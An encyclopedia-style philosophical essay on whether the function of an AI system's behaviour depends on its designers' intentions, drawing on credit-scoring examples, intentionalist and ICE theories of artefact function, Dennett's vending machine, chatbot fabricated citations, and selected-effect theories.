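# Whether the function of an AI system's behaviour depends on what its designers intended

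## What a question about an AI system's output can be asking for

In the philosophy of biology and technology, a thing's function is what it is for or what it contributes to something larger. Hearts have the function of pumping blood, and corkscrews have the function of pulling corks. An engineer might likewise explain an AI system's output by saying that the system is for scoring loan applications, or that some small part of it is there to detect late payments. It is easy to say where a corkscrew's function comes from, because somebody shaped the spiral to grip cork. In a modern AI system, by contrast, an automatic procedure produced the inner parts, using data and a training target that engineers chose. It is therefore an open question whether the functions of those parts have to depend on what the designers intended.

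"Function" also has a mathematical sense, a rule that pairs each input with an output. "Mapping" is the safer word for that, because the two senses appear close together. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024), a survey of what AI researchers could borrow from neuroscience, asks "What is the function of a neural system?" and in the next sentence describes outputs "as a function of inputs". An "objective function" is also a mapping, from outputs to a score, and its name is no evidence about what anyone wants the system for.

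### How a network gets its weights

An artificial neural network is a large calculation made of small repeated steps. Each unit, or neuron, takes in a list of numbers, combines them, and passes the result to neurons in the next layer. Every connection has a weight, a number that sets how much one neuron's result counts in the next one's sum. Once the weights are fixed, so is the mapping. (A chatbot usually adds a random draw among likely words at the end, which is why it can answer the same question in two ways.)

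The weights start out random, so the network's first outputs are useless. To train the network, developers choose an objective, or loss, which is a formula that assigns a high number to bad outputs and a low number to good ones. Gradient descent then calculates how steeply the loss would rise or fall if each weight changed slightly, and moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. A weight w becomes w − η × ∂L/∂w, where L is the loss, ∂L/∂w is its slope with respect to w, and η is a small step size.

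Suppose a network has a single weight, w, and computes a credit score by multiplying an applicant's income, in thousands, by w. With w = 10 and an income of 40, the output is 400. A human assessor gave this applicant 520. The squared-error loss is 120² = 14,400, and its slope with respect to w is 2 × (400 − 520) × 40 = −9,600. With a step size of 0.0001, the update adds 0.96 to w, which raises the output to about 438 and reduces the loss to about 6,660. Real training repeats this over enormous numbers of examples, and the largest models have hundreds of billions of weights.

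People chose the 520, the squared error and the step size, but nobody chose the new value of 10.96. Zednik's *Solving the Black Box Problem* (2019) describes machine learning in general this way. Developers choose the architecture, the learning algorithm and the learning environment, but typically not the values of the weights, so they do not wholly determine how the system solves its problem. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) acknowledges that they also mostly do not understand the resulting mechanism, meaning the organised parts and operations that turn an input into an output. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) uses the slogan "Neural networks aren't built; they're grown," which fits the weights better than it fits the data, the objective and the architecture, since people choose those.

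An assistant such as a chatbot goes through more than one round of training. Developers first train a language model to predict the next word (strictly, the next word fragment) in a large body of text. The resulting model can continue text but does not yet answer questions helpfully. Developers then fine-tune it by training the same weights further on new material, usually starting with examples of good answers. Next, they ask people to compare pairs of answers, train a second network to predict which answer people will prefer, and use its predictions as a score. Further updates make high-scoring answers more likely. Some of the feedback is automated. Another model may grade answers against written guidelines, or a program may check whether generated code passes its tests. The data, the objective, the feedback and the sequence of weight updates together make up the model's training history.

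The task on which training updates lowered a system's loss can be quite different from what people want the system for. He and colleagues point out that the builder of a network specifies its objective, and that a large language model's abilities go well beyond the next-word prediction mentioned in that objective. A system's deployment function is what people design, deploy or use it to do, whatever they trained it on.

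### Lucie's 550

Cappelen and Dever's *Making AI Intelligible* (2021) tells a story about Lucie, who applies for a mortgage on her bank's website. She fills in her financial history and gives the bank access to her social media accounts. A few minutes later the bank refuses her because her credit score is 550, which is very poor. No human took part in the decision. The score came from SmartCredit, a neural network with ten layers of 128 neurons and about 150,000 weighted connections, which turns a list of about 100,000 integers into a number between 1 and 1000. Its programmers trained it on millions of old cases, each with the score that a human credit assessor had given.

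Cappelen and Dever want to know what, if anything, makes "550" mean that Lucie is a bad risk. The story also illustrates a simpler point, which is that when Lucie asks why she got this output, she could be asking for at least four things.

Why-questions can have several good answers, in AI and elsewhere. Besold and Uckelman (2018), in *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations*, use the example "Why is that car red?" Possible answers are that it reflects light at wavelengths of roughly 625 to 740 nanometres, that someone painted it red, that red is the owner's favourite colour, and that the dealer had nothing else in stock. All four can be true of the same car, and which of them counts as an explanation depends on who is asking and what they want to do with the answer.

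Lucie might want the computation. The bank lets her watch it, and she sees numbers pass from layer to layer until the network outputs 550. She points at one neuron in the middle, whose output begins with 13,483, and asks what she can learn about herself from it. The bank replies that she can learn nothing from that number alone, and that the whole sequence is too long for anyone to follow. Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, would say that she has still been shown an explanation. They take four standard philosophical accounts of scientific explanation (deduction from laws, inference from statistical regularities, the tracing of causal processes, and the description of a mechanism's parts and activities) and argue that each applies to neural networks as it does to anything else. They hold that complexity can make an explanation harder to understand without making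 it any less an explanation, though Lucie could fairly reply that she wanted one she could use.

Or she might want the training history, which explains why the network computes this mapping rather than another. The bank tells her that the same initial program, given different training data, could have learned to evaluate political affiliation or guess people's favourite films. Nobody can learn this just by inspecting the finished weights. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) observes that research has mostly described the mechanisms inside networks and done less to explain how and why they form. *Position* (2026), which urges researchers to study training as it unfolds, shows why this matters with the example of selectivity, the tendency of single neurons to respond to one kind of input. In networks that perform well, selectivity turned out to be left over from early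 training, though it had seemed key to how networks work.

A third question is about purpose, and the answer is that SmartCredit produced a credit score because the bank uses it to get credit scores. People designed the system for a social role, and banks keep it in that role because they think it fills it. Cappelen and Dever stress that it is not a "found artefact" that happens to turn numbers into other numbers. Purpose is easy to confuse with training objective. The loan-risk system in Zednik's example learns from whether earlier applicants repaid their loans, whereas SmartCredit learns to agree with human assessors. If two banks put these systems to the same use, the systems would have the same deployment function but different objectives. An applicant of a kind that the old assessors habitually underrated might do badly with SmartCredit and well with the other system.

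Finally, Lucie may want a justification. She would like to know what to change before she applies again, and to have some assurance that the bank has not treated her arbitrarily. "The algorithm said no" gives her neither; Besold and Uckelman compare it to telling a child "Because I said so". A refusal could be unjust even if the trace of the computation were complete and accurate. For instance, the network might have come to associate a foreign place of birth with high risk, which Zednik expects a regulator to look for. Zednik took the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation to give applicants some claim to know which factors counted against them, though he noted in 2019 that scholars disputed whether it created a right to explanation.

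### Tinbergen's questions, asked of machines

Biologists have had a scheme for sorting such questions since 1963, when Niko Tinbergen, a founder of the study of animal behaviour, distinguished four questions about what an animal does. In 2019 Rahwan, Cebrian and colleagues applied the four to machines in *Machine behaviour*. For SmartCredit, the questions are roughly as follows.

| Question | Asked of an animal | Asked of SmartCredit |
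| --- | --- | --- |
| Mechanism | What in the animal produces the behaviour, and what triggers it? | How do the weights turn Lucie's data into 550? |
| Development | How does the individual acquire the behaviour? | Which cases and which updates led to these weights? |
| Function | What does the behaviour do for survival and reproduction? | Which effects of its scores lead banks to keep it and copy it? |
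| Evolution | How did the behaviour arise over generations? | Which earlier systems and market pressures led lenders to this kind of network? |

Mechanism and development correspond reasonably well to Lucie's computation and training history. Justification has no row, since animals aren't asked to justify their behaviour. Function is harder to match. Rahwan and colleagues define the function of a machine's behaviour by the consequences that make it persist or spread, which its makers need not have intended. They mention trading strategies that spread because developers carry them from one company to the next, or because rivals reverse-engineer them. They also mention social media sites that maximise engagement, which may outlast competitors that do not, and may also put their users in filter bubbles that nobody intended.

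In restating the four questions for research on the insides of AI systems, He and colleagues put the function question as what purpose the machine serves "or what consequence does it bring". These can differ, because a purpose is something that someone has, while a consequence can occur without anyone wanting it. For animals, there is no need to choose between the two, because no one designed them. But algorithms, as Rahwan and colleagues say, "have a designer with an objective in the background", so either the designer's purpose or theSystem's consequences could count as the function.

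### The designer requirement

One way to settle the competition is the designer requirement, the claim that a behaviour or part of an AI system has a function only if the system's designers intended it to have that function, directly or by derivation.

Without the last three words, almost no component of a trained network could meet the requirement for having a function. No programmer had any intention about the neuron that produced 13,483, but it might still have a function at second hand if it helps to produce the credit scores that the programmers did intend. The "only if" in the claim makes intention necessary but leaves open whether it is enough, so a potter who means a teapot to cure colds need not have given it that function.

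The appeal of tying function to designers' intentions is easiest to see when a system goes wrong. Zednik retells an old and probably apocryphal story about a network that was trained to tell friendly tanks from enemy ones but learned to sort them by the weather, because the friendly tanks in its training photographs all stood in sunshine. An investigator can establish that the network responds to clouds without knowing what its designers intended. But to say that it fails to do what it is supposed to do, the investigator seems to need a standard, and the designers' intentions are an obvious place to look for one. Some philosophers instead find the standard in selected functions, which are the past effects that explain why something was kept or copied. Others settle for causal-role functions, which are what a part contributes to a capacity of the whole system.

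The claim that functions depend on designers could mean any of three things. On the constitutive reading, the designers' intent is what makes something a component's function. Without it, the component has effects, but there is no further fact about what it is for. On the explanatory reading, nobody has explained an output until they have cited what the designers intended. On the evidential reading, investigators cannot discover a function unless they know what the designers intended.

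These are different claims, and an argument for one may not affect the others. Someone who finds a corkscrew in a drawer can work out what it is for by looking at it and trying it on a bottle. The maker's intention may well have given it that function, but the finder did not need to consult the maker. So the constitutive reading could be true even if the evidential one is false. Cappelen and Dever discuss a pocket calculator that shows 125 when someone types 58 + 67. It may be a calculator only because people meant it to be one, but an account of its circuits would still explain why it showed that number.

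Intent can help explain a trait without constituting its function. Wheat grains are large partly because farmers wanted large grains, so a full explanation of their size includes the farmers' aims. But on most accounts, the starch in a grain is for feeding the seedling, whatever the farmers wanted. Similarly, evidence can depend on intent. A bank employee who sees Zednik's loan-risk system return 0.794 may have to ask its makers whether a high number means high risk, but needing their help does not show that their intentions make the system a risk assessor.

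Cappelen and Dever built a case to test a view about meaning, but it also bears on the constitutive reading in particular. StopSignDetector is a network for self-driving cars that makes a red light blink when a stop sign is ahead. Its programmer perversely decides that the blinking light will now announce giraffes, and changes nothing in the code. If the programmer's present intention determines the function, the car now has a very bad giraffe detector, which hardly anyone will want to say. In a parallel case about medical software, the sceptic in their dialogue objects that the system's whole training history had shaped it into a medical detector, and that a programmer's whim about what it prints cannot change that. A defender of the constitutive reading can reply that the intention that counts is the one that guided the training, not what the programmer thinks afterwards. But then the intention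 and the training history support the same answer, so we can no longer use the case to tell which of them determines the function.

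## Functions that come from the intentions of makers and users

On a familiar view, usually called intentionalism, the function of an ordinary artefact is whatever its maker meant it to do. The designer requirement applies this view to AI. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artifact* counts Karen Neander, John Searle and Lynne Rudder Baker among the view's defenders, though some of them require rather more of an intention than others.

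Neander wrote in 1991 that a thing has a function as soon as its designer "believes or hopes" that it will have a certain effect and selects it for that purpose. On her account, users can confer functions as well as makers. Someone who pounds in a nail with the heel of a shoe gives the heel a function, just as the designer of a hammer gives one to the hammer. Searle was interested in things like money, whose physical make-up hardly matters. Gold ingots and bitcoin are both media of exchange because enough people accept them as such, so the intention belongs to a community. Baker requires more than Neander. She denies that a sheet of scrap metal would become a stop sign if a cosmic ray turned it red, with white letters that spell STOP. To make a stop sign, somebody has to understand what stop signs do, know how to construct one, intend to construct one, and more or less succeed.

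### Inventions and breakdowns

Intentionalism accounts well for the functions of new inventions. Artiga, in *A Dual-Aspect Theory of Artifact Function*, gives the example of Otto Gideon Sundback's zipper. The first one was already for joining two edges of cloth, though no zipper had ever done so. If functions came only from the past successes of a kind of thing, the first zipper would have had none. If it was an early prototype that didn't work, its present performance wouldn't give it a function either. Yet Sundback could surely have thought that it was for joining edges and needed more work. Philosophers who leave intentions out can deny that failed prototypes have functions, or they can appeal to intention in this one case. Ruth Millikan, whose theory otherwise rests on histories of copying, appeals to intention through what she calls derived functions.

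Broken things are the other common example. De Ridder (2006), in *The (Alleged) Inherent Normativity of Technological Explanations*, imagines a car that has started every morning for a year and then one morning does not. Its owner can complain that it ought to start. The owner has also regularly used the car to get a child to sleep, until one day the child stays awake. The complaint that the car ought to have sent the child to sleep is much weaker. De Ridder attributes the difference to the engineers, who designed the car to provide transport. A driver who knows this is entitled to expect it to start, even with no experience of the car or knowledge of how an engine works. The expectation also has legal support, and many warranties cover only the damage that occurs in proper use. De Ridder adds the condition that designers are competent, which means that they must mostly have correct beliefs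 about how their products work, build them skilfully, and tell the truth about what they are for.

The car example shows that makers' intentions can set a standard, but not that they are the only thing that can. Hearts also malfunction, and unless a creator designed them, nobody meant them to pump blood.

Intentionalists also have to limit which intentions can give a thing a function. De Ridder describes a mad designer who sets out to build a spacecraft from matchsticks. If the designer's hope is enough, as Neander thought, then the result has the function of space travel. De Ridder finds this crazy, and wants some evidence that a thing of that sort could do what its maker intends.

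### The ICE theory

Wybo Houkes and Pieter Vermaas, two Dutch philosophers of technology, built that demand for evidence into a theory. They called it ICE, for intention, causal role and evolution, because it draws on three families of function theory. "Evolution" here mostly means people passing on instructions. The theory's basic notion is the use plan, a series of considered actions towards a practical goal, at least one of which involves handling the artefact. In the theory, designing a thing is mainly devising a use plan for it. In *Produced to Use*, Houkes and Vermaas (2009) even argue that use plans should replace functions as the basis for saying what an artefact is.

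De Ridder quotes the theory's definition from 2004, which runs roughly as follows. A person *a* is justified in ascribing a capacity *f* to an artefact *x* as its function, relative to a use plan *p* and a supporting account *A*, if and only if:

- (I) *a* believes that *x* has the capacity *f* when someone handles it as *p* prescribes, and that if *p* reaches its goal, this is partly because of *f*;
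- (C) *a* can justify these two beliefs on the basis of *A*; and
- (E) the designers who developed *p* intentionally selected *x* for *f*, and intentionally communicated *p* to other people.

Van Eck and Weber (2014), in *Function Ascription and Explanation*, apply this account to the computer mouse. The capacity is to indicate positions on a screen. The plan is to slide the mouse over the desk, watch the pointer and click, and the goal is to give the computer commands without touching the keyboard. Under condition I, a person has to believe that the mouse can indicate positions when someone slides it, and that this is part of why the plan works. A mouse can also hold down a sheet of paper, but that contributes nothing to the plan, so it is not a function of the mouse relative to that plan. A doctor who hands out placebos fails condition I because the doctor doesn't believe that the pills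 have the capacity the patient hopes for.

Condition C requires reasons, and several kinds count. An engineer might have circuit diagrams and prototype test results, while someone who has just bought the mouse might only have read the box. People who hang up an old horseshoe may sincerely believe that it brings luck, but they typically can't justify the belief, so they meet condition I but not condition C.

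Condition E is about history. Detonating gas is not a function of light switches, because no designer selected them for that capacity or passed on a plan for using them that way, even though anyone could have good reasons to think a switch might ignite leaking gas. Van Eck and Weber quote a later version of the theory, from 2011, in which condition E is about testimony. The person has either communicated the plan to others and vouched for the beliefs, or received the plan along with testimony that the designer holds those beliefs. In both versions, the history can be short. It can begin with the design process, so even the first nuclear power plant could have a function.

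Malfunction is a problem for the theory. De Ridder imagines that a practical joker has taken the microphone out of someone's phone. Until the owner finds out, they justifiably believe that the phone can carry a conversation, and may ascribe that function to it. Once they find out, they lose the belief and therefore, by condition I, the right to say that the phone is for talking to people, which can't be right. De Ridder therefore extends condition I to cover a belief that the phone has *or should have* the capacity. The owner may hold that belief because the phone would have worked without the joker's interference, or because of what its designers told people about it. The second reason relies heavily on the designers' word, which moves the theory closer to plain intentionalism.

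ICE is a theory of when people may ascribe functions, and this is a bit different from a theory of what functions are. So a supporter of the constitutive reading of the designer requirement can't simply cite it. (In 2004 its inventors did go further, and described a function as a capacity that has a preferential status in the context of certain actions and beliefs. They meant the actions and beliefs of users as well as designers.)

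Van Eck and Weber have an odd result for the explanatory reading, because they argue that we can explain why an artefact exists without mentioning its function. Asked why anyone produced the computer mouse, one could answer that Douglas Engelbart justifiably ascribed to it the function of indicating positions on a screen. They think it is better to give his goal, his use plan, his reasons and the people he talked to, after which the word "function" is no longer needed. Engelbart's intentions explain why there are computer mice, and talk of the mouse's function is only a first step towards that explanation. When an artefact stops working, however, they argue that function talk is indispensable. An account of what each part was there to contribute leads to the fault more directly than a complete account of the mechanism, which would include many irrelevant details.

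### New uses and impossible ones

People often use things for purposes their makers never had in mind. The philosopher Beth Preston, who holds that intentions don't establish functions, points out that plates hold food but can also serve as saucers for potted plants or, in a stack, press the moisture out of tofu. She distinguishes a plate's proper function, which is to hold food, from its system functions, which depend on what it is doing in a particular arrangement. Intentionalists find this distinction harder to draw, because the cook who stacks plates on tofu has an intention just as the potter did. If functions come from intentions alone, it isn't obvious why the potter's should count for more.

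An ICE theorist can answer that the potter passed on a plan with the plates, whereas the cook kept theirs private. But a cook can also pass on a plan by writing a cookbook. De Ridder accepts that when a new use gradually becomes standard, the users' beliefs and intentions can ground a function just as the designers' did. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hilary Kornblith thinks that the users' concept of an artefact seems decisive once people have stopped using it for its maker's purpose.

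Some artefacts cannot do what people make them for. Preston calls this a "phantom function", which *The Problem of Phantom Functions* defines as a function associated with a kind of artefact that is structurally incapable of performing it. Fertility talismans are an example. Artiga mentions the nazar, an eye-shaped amulet against the evil eye, and the time machine that Ali Razeghi claimed in 2013 to have invented. Newspapers questioned whether the machine worked, but generally not whether it was for time travel. Bug zappers may be another example. People buy them to reduce the number of mosquitoes nearby, but some evidence suggests that they increase it.

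Phantom functions seem to support intentionalism, because the intention is the only reason to ascribe a function to such an object. ICE theorists can't make full use of this support. They can say that the owner of an amulet ascribes a function to it, but they have to add that the owner isn't justified. So intentions account for phantom functions only if they need no evidence behind them, and then the matchstick spacecraft is for space travel after all. One could reply that the amulets are different because whole communities make and copy them, while the spacecraft is one person's fantasy. That seems right, but it appeals to a tradition as well as an intention.

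Artiga's theory includes both past success and intention. In a paradigm case of artefact function, people have reproduced things of that type partly because of some effect, and an agent with control over the thing designs it, produces it or means to use it for that effect. An amulet wouldn't be a paradigm case, because people intend it to have an effect that amulets have no record of producing. Nor would a totem pole that strengthens a tribe's sense of identity without anyone in the tribe intending or noticing this. Preston later proposed a criterion that allows phantom functions, such as the amulet's, to be proper functions. *The Problem of Phantom Functions* objects that her criterion can't account for what makes a function proper, including the idea that the thing ought to have this effect.

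Suppose a company sells a network that is meant to tell from people's faces whether they are lying, and faces turn out to carry no such information. On Neander's account, the network is for detecting lies but is no good at it. An ICE theorist would say that once this is known, nobody can justifiably call it a lie detector, unless the company's word is enough to establish that it *should* detect lies.

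### A vending machine in Panama

The views discussed so far give users some of the makers' authority over function. Daniel Dennett tried to reduce the makers' authority further. His *The Interpretation of Texts, People and Other Artifacts* (1990) opens with a remark by W. Wimsatt and M. Beardsley that we infer a maker's intention only because the artefact works. Dennett holds that people find out what an unfamiliar object is for by asking what it would be best at, and that this is more reliable than relying on its developer's intention. An inventor would then be in much the same position as any other well-informed user. His critics answer that archaeologists and ordinary people do rely on intentions, and have to if they want a simple and precise interpretation. This part of the argument bears only on the evidential reading of the designer requirement.

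Dennett's vending machine is a more direct challenge. An American company designs and builds a soft-drink machine with a device, which Dennett calls a two-bitser, for accepting US quarters and rejecting everything else. Inserting a quarter puts the device into a physical state, Q. Some other objects, of kind K, also put it into Q, and when they do, the device is in error.

Somebody then moves the machine to Panama, where there is a coin, the quarter-balboa, that affects it in the same way as a US quarter. Nobody adjusts the machine, so it goes into state Q for the same objects as before, but different occasions now count as mistakes. The quarter-balboa, which was a slug in the United States, is now the correct coin, and a US quarter is a slug. Dennett grants that the machine began as a detector of US quarters and that nobody would have bothered to build it without that purpose, but the purpose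 doesn't settle what counts as an error in Panama.

An intentionalist can accept all of this. Suppose somebody in Panama wanted a machine that would take quarter-balboas, chose this one because it would, and told customers which coin to put in. That is a use plan, and in ICE terms the person who devised it is a designer. Neander could say the same, given what she says about the heel of the shoe. The example therefore counts against the manufacturer's authority, but not against intentions in general. A counterexample to those would need a machine whose function changed without anyone in Panama having a relevant intention, and it's hard to think of a convincing one. Even if customers found the machine on a dock, where it had arrived by mistake, they would still be putting in coins to get drinks. This reply does mean that "designer" covers anyone who finds a use for a thing and tells other people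 about it.

Preston's argument would survive the reply, since she aims it at users' intentions as much as makers'. People form intentions to make plates in cultures that already have plates, and no one can intend to use a plate as a saucer for a potted plant unless there are both plates and potted plants. Because the same social process reproduces the plates and the intentions, she thinks it is no longer reasonable to ask whether the purpose or the function came first. Intentionalists can answer that even if a potter learned from other potters to want plates, it doesn't follow that the wanting plays no part in what the plates are for. Preston does make it less plausible that the explanation ends in the potter's own mind. Her account is weakest on the failed zipper, which had nothing to inherit a function from.

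### Who designed it?

Even for a plate, it can be unclear who counts as the maker. One person may design the plate, another may throw it, and a third may have commissioned it. Design and production are often collaborative, so an intentionalist needs to explain how a group can intend something. With AI systems, it can also be hard to say who belongs to the group.

Suppose an insurance company has a chatbot on its website. One team at an AI developer pretrained the model, the first stage of training, in which it learned to predict text, and another team fine-tuned it. The insurer then wrote a page of instructions and presented the chatbot to the public as a claims adviser. One customer uses it to draft a furious letter to the insurer. The pretraining team had never heard of the insurer, and the insurer did not have this use in mind.

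ICE handles this well by making every function relative to a plan. The pretraining team is like a manufacturer of components, whose use plans are mainly for other designers. Relative to the team's plan, the model's function is to be a good base for fine-tuning. Relative to the insurer's plan, its function is to advise on claims. The customer has a private use for it, which may become standard if enough customers pass on the idea. ICE provides no answer to what the chatbot is for independently of any plan.

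But the designer requirement refers to "the system's designers" without any such relativity, so we have to decide who they are. If only the developer's staff count, advising on claims is not a function of the chatbot, even though that is the only reason the insurer pays for it. If the insurer counts as well, people can give a model new functions after all its training. An ICE theorist can still explain why the programmer of StopSignDetector couldn't give it the function of announcing giraffes. The programmer can decide what the blinking light means, but can't justify believing that the network can detect giraffes. The insurer can at least test whether the chatbot gives sound advice about claims. So deployers can confer functions, but only those they have evidence the system can perform.

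Ferrario (2025), in *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, classifies AI systems by the technical capability that people design them to fulfil, such as predicting individual credit risk scores. SmartCredit would be easy to classify this way, but a general-purpose model is harder because the pretraining team, the fine-tuners and the insurer would each name a different capability. Ferrario also regards retraining as essential to AI systems, so the people who set a system's purpose may change from year to year.

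De Ridder thinks that drivers may take engineers' word because engineers mostly have correct beliefs about how cars work. AI developers mostly don't know how their networks work, but De Ridder also accepts practical experience and prototype tests as grounds for a designer's beliefs. Users may therefore take developers' word about as far as the testing extends. Steven Vogel, an environmental philosopher discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, argues that every builder relies on processes that the builder did not design and does not fully understand. A potter, for example, may know little about the chemistry of the kiln. AI still differs from pottery in that nobody chose the network's weights, whereas the potter chose the shape of the plate.

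AI systems now write much of the code that developers use to build further AI systems, which makes authorship harder to determine. If a coding model writes the program that removes unsuitable pages from the training data, it is unclear who meant the program to remove those pages. *The Death of the Legal Author* (Rabanos and Spaić, 2026) describes a parallel case in law. In 2023 the city council of Porto Alegre, Brazil, passed an act that ChatGPT had written entirely. A councillor, Ramiro Rosário, had entered a 49-word prompt and received a full draft with justifications, and he did not disclose where it came from. Rabanos and Spaić argue that ChatGPT writes such texts without any intention, and that the texts can still be law.

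An intentionalist might say that the councillors supplied the intention when they voted, and that an engineer who reads and accepts code written by a model likewise adopts its purposes. This is persuasive when someone has read the code. An engineer who accepts a thousand lines unread intends only that the program should do its job, so any functions of the individual lines must derive from that intention. Alternatively, one could credit the coding model with intentions and count it as one of the designers. The designer requirement does not restrict designers to humans, and the usual philosophical definition of an artefact allows for animal makers such as beavers.

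### What a chatbot is for

In 2023 a lawyer used ChatGPT to prepare a court filing that cited cases that did not exist. Whether ChatGPT malfunctioned depends on what it is for, and people have given at least three answers.

One answer is that a chatbot is for predicting text. If so, the invented cases may not be a failure, because a plausible name, court and year are what one would expect to come next in such a document. This answer is based on the pretraining objective. But a training objective differs from a deployment function, and hardly anyone consults a chatbot to find out which word is likely to come next. Prediction is a reasonable answer if the question is about the pretrained model and the plans of the team that made it.

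Hicks, Humphries and Slater (2024), in *ChatGPT is Bullshit*, say that ChatGPT's function is to imitate human speech. In their view, its designers built it to produce text that sounds as if a person had written it, and the same process produces both true and false sentences. A made-up legal citation would then be a successful imitation of a real one. They object to calling such output a hallucination, because the word suggests that the system is trying to describe the world and has misperceived it. They prefer "bullshit", in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of talk that is indifferent to whether it is true. They classify ChatGPT's output as "soft" bullshit, which requires only a lack of concern for the truth. They are more tentative about whether it is also "hard" bullshit, which requires an intention to deceive the audience about what the speaker is up to, because that depends on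 whether ChatGPT can have intentions.

*Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* also appeals to design but reaches the opposite conclusion, that the programmers designed ChatGPT to produce true sentences relevant to particular queries. The argument is about proper names. On Saul Kripke's picture of names, someone who wrongly thinks that Einstein invented the atomic bomb can still refer to Einstein, because a chain of speakers connects this use of the name to him. The philosopher Steffen Koch has proposed that a language model joins such chains through the texts in its training data. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* denies this, arguing that training uses those texts only as data about which words follow which, and that someone who counts the occurrences of "and" in books by Kant and A. J. Ayer is not taking part in a conversation with them.

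A name in a machine's output can refer to someone because of how people have arranged to use the machine. Suppose a bank's computer sends an email to "Samuel" at an address shared by a father and son of that name. No one at the bank has either Samuel in mind, but the name refers to only one of them because the bank and its customers have a standing arrangement for such messages. Similarly, a thermostat that displays "The temperature is 70.3 F" displays a truth, although it has no intentions, because people designed it to display true sentences and it is working. On this view, ChatGPT's sentences are true or false for the same reason.

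Parts of this argument are shaky. The comparison with counting "and" is hard to reconcile with a later claim in the same essay, that training gives the model an implicit semantics and a conception of the world. Some of the essay's evidence about how ChatGPT works is also just what ChatGPT said when asked, on the assumption that it was repeating public documentation. The comparison with a thermostat is the more serious problem. A thermostat's manufacturer can connect the display to a sensor and check it against the temperature. A chatbot's designers would need something comparable to make it a device for stating truths in the same sense, and Hicks, Humphries and Slater think they have nothing like it.

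They had a stronger case when most of the feedback came from people's preferences between answers, which reward whatever sounds right to the person comparing them. Automated tests of generated code instead reward code that passes them. These tests cover only part of what people ask about, and they don't show that a chatbot is a general device for stating truths. But they can justify designers' belief that it has the capacity to get some things right, which ICE requires.

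For the lawyer's chatbot, the use plan seems to matter more than training. People type in a question, read the answer and rely on it, and companies offer chatbots to the public for this purpose. Under that plan, the chatbot's function is to answer questions, fluent imitation is a means to that end, and an invented case is a failure. How bad a failure it is depends on the rest of the plan. If the company also tells users to check anything important, the lawyer left out a step, a little like a driver who hasn't put petrol in the car. The same chatbot can have a different function on another occasion. Someone who asks it for a ghost story wants an imitation of human writing and doesn't need any of it to be true.

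This verdict rests on intentions, mostly those of deployers and users. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* uses a thought experiment to argue that intentions can't be left out. A copy of a language model comes into existence by accident, with no designers and no training on anything that people wrote. It produces the same sentences as the original, but according to the essay they would not be truths. Many readers will agree, but the accident removes both the designers and the training history, and the essay concedes to Koch that the training texts matter because people wrote them intentionally. A better test would keep the training and remove only the intention that the system should answer questions.

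## Functions that come from selection, without a designer

Biologists say that zebras have stripes because stripes deter biting flies, and they don't suppose that anybody designed the zebra. Garson (2024), in *Functions and Populations*, gives the usual explanation. Biting flies tended not to land on the striped ancestors of today's zebras, for reasons nobody fully understands, and those ancestors left more offspring than stripeless ones did. A stripe has to exist before it can deter a fly, so the explanation relies on earlier stripes, whose effect on flies is part of the reason that there are stripes now.

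This kind of function depends on a thing's history and doesn't require a designer. It is hard to say which histories give a thing a function, since many things persist because of what they do, and most of them have no function.

### Wright's formula and the leaking hose

Larry Wright proposed a very short definition in 1973. The function of X is Z if and only if:

- X is there because it does Z, and
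- Z is a consequence of X's being there.

Godfrey-Smith (1993) remarks in *Functions* that philosophers had by then got used to definitions "at least six lines long". Wright's definition could be brief partly because he required less of an explanation. Earlier writers wanted the function of the heart to imply that hearts exist, which it does not. Wright thought an explanation only had to cite something that made the alternatives less likely.

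He meant the formula to cover artefacts as well as organs, and its main merit is that it separates functions from accidental benefits. Doctors find the heart's thumping useful, but thumping is not the heart's function, because it doesn't explain why people have hearts.

Christopher Boorse replied in 1976 with a story about a scientist whose laser draws chlorine gas through a rubber hose. The hose breaks. The scientist notices, but the escaping gas knocks him out before he can mend it. The break is still there because it releases gas, and the release of gas is a consequence of the break. Wright's formula therefore implies that the function of the break is to release gas.

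More cases like this are easy to make up. Godfrey-Smith adapts another of Boorse's, in which a small rock holds up a larger one in a fast stream and would wash away if it didn't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* describes one that Wright conceded. A man grips a pole, and an electric current runs through him and stops him letting go, so by Wright's formula the function of his grip is to let the current through. Wright has since added that the consequence must be a "virtue", which in biology means an adaptive effect. That presumably rules out the leak, which benefits nobody, but outside biology the formula now needs a separate account of virtue.

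Broken things are also a problem. The second clause requires that Z result from X's being there, and a stopped heart doesn't pump. Yet a stopped heart is exactly what people want to describe as failing to do its job.

### A history of selection

Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander both replace Wright's "because" with a particular kind of history. In *Functions as Selected Effects* (1991), Neander defines the function of an organism's part as doing whatever parts of that type did that helped the organism's ancestors pass on their genes, and so caused natural selection to favour the genes for the part. This is a selected function. Millikan's term is "proper function", and her version covers more than organisms.

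On this account, the leak has no function, because it was not copied from earlier leaks or selected over other breaks for leaking more. The heart's function is to pump blood, because earlier hearts pumped blood, which helped animals survive and breed, and their descendants have hearts for that reason. Earlier hearts also thumped, but the thumping did not help any animal survive, so it is a by-product.

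A useful effect can still be a by-product. Godfrey-Smith takes an example from the biologist Richard Levins. In many invertebrates, warmth speeds up development and makes the adult smaller, and smaller fruit flies are more likely to dry out. In one Middle Eastern population, the hot places are also the humid ones, so the flies grow larger in the dry places, which helps protect them. Around Puerto Rico, the hot places are dry, so the flies are small where they are most at risk of drying out. Godfrey-Smith denies that this effect of temperature has the function of adjusting size to humidity, even in the Middle Eastern flies. It is an inevitable result of a fly's body chemistry and would occur whether or not it helped.

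Selection history also explains malfunction. A heart has the function of pumping because of what earlier hearts did, so it keeps that function even if its current state prevents it from pumping. Millikan (1989), in *In Defense of Proper Functions*, argues that theories based only on present facts can't properly distinguish having a function from being able to perform it. It is unclear what a broken can opener would need to have in common with working ones to count as a can opener. Looking similar isn't enough, since driftwood can look very like an oar without being one. Typical performance doesn't settle function either, since most mating displays may fail to attract a mate.

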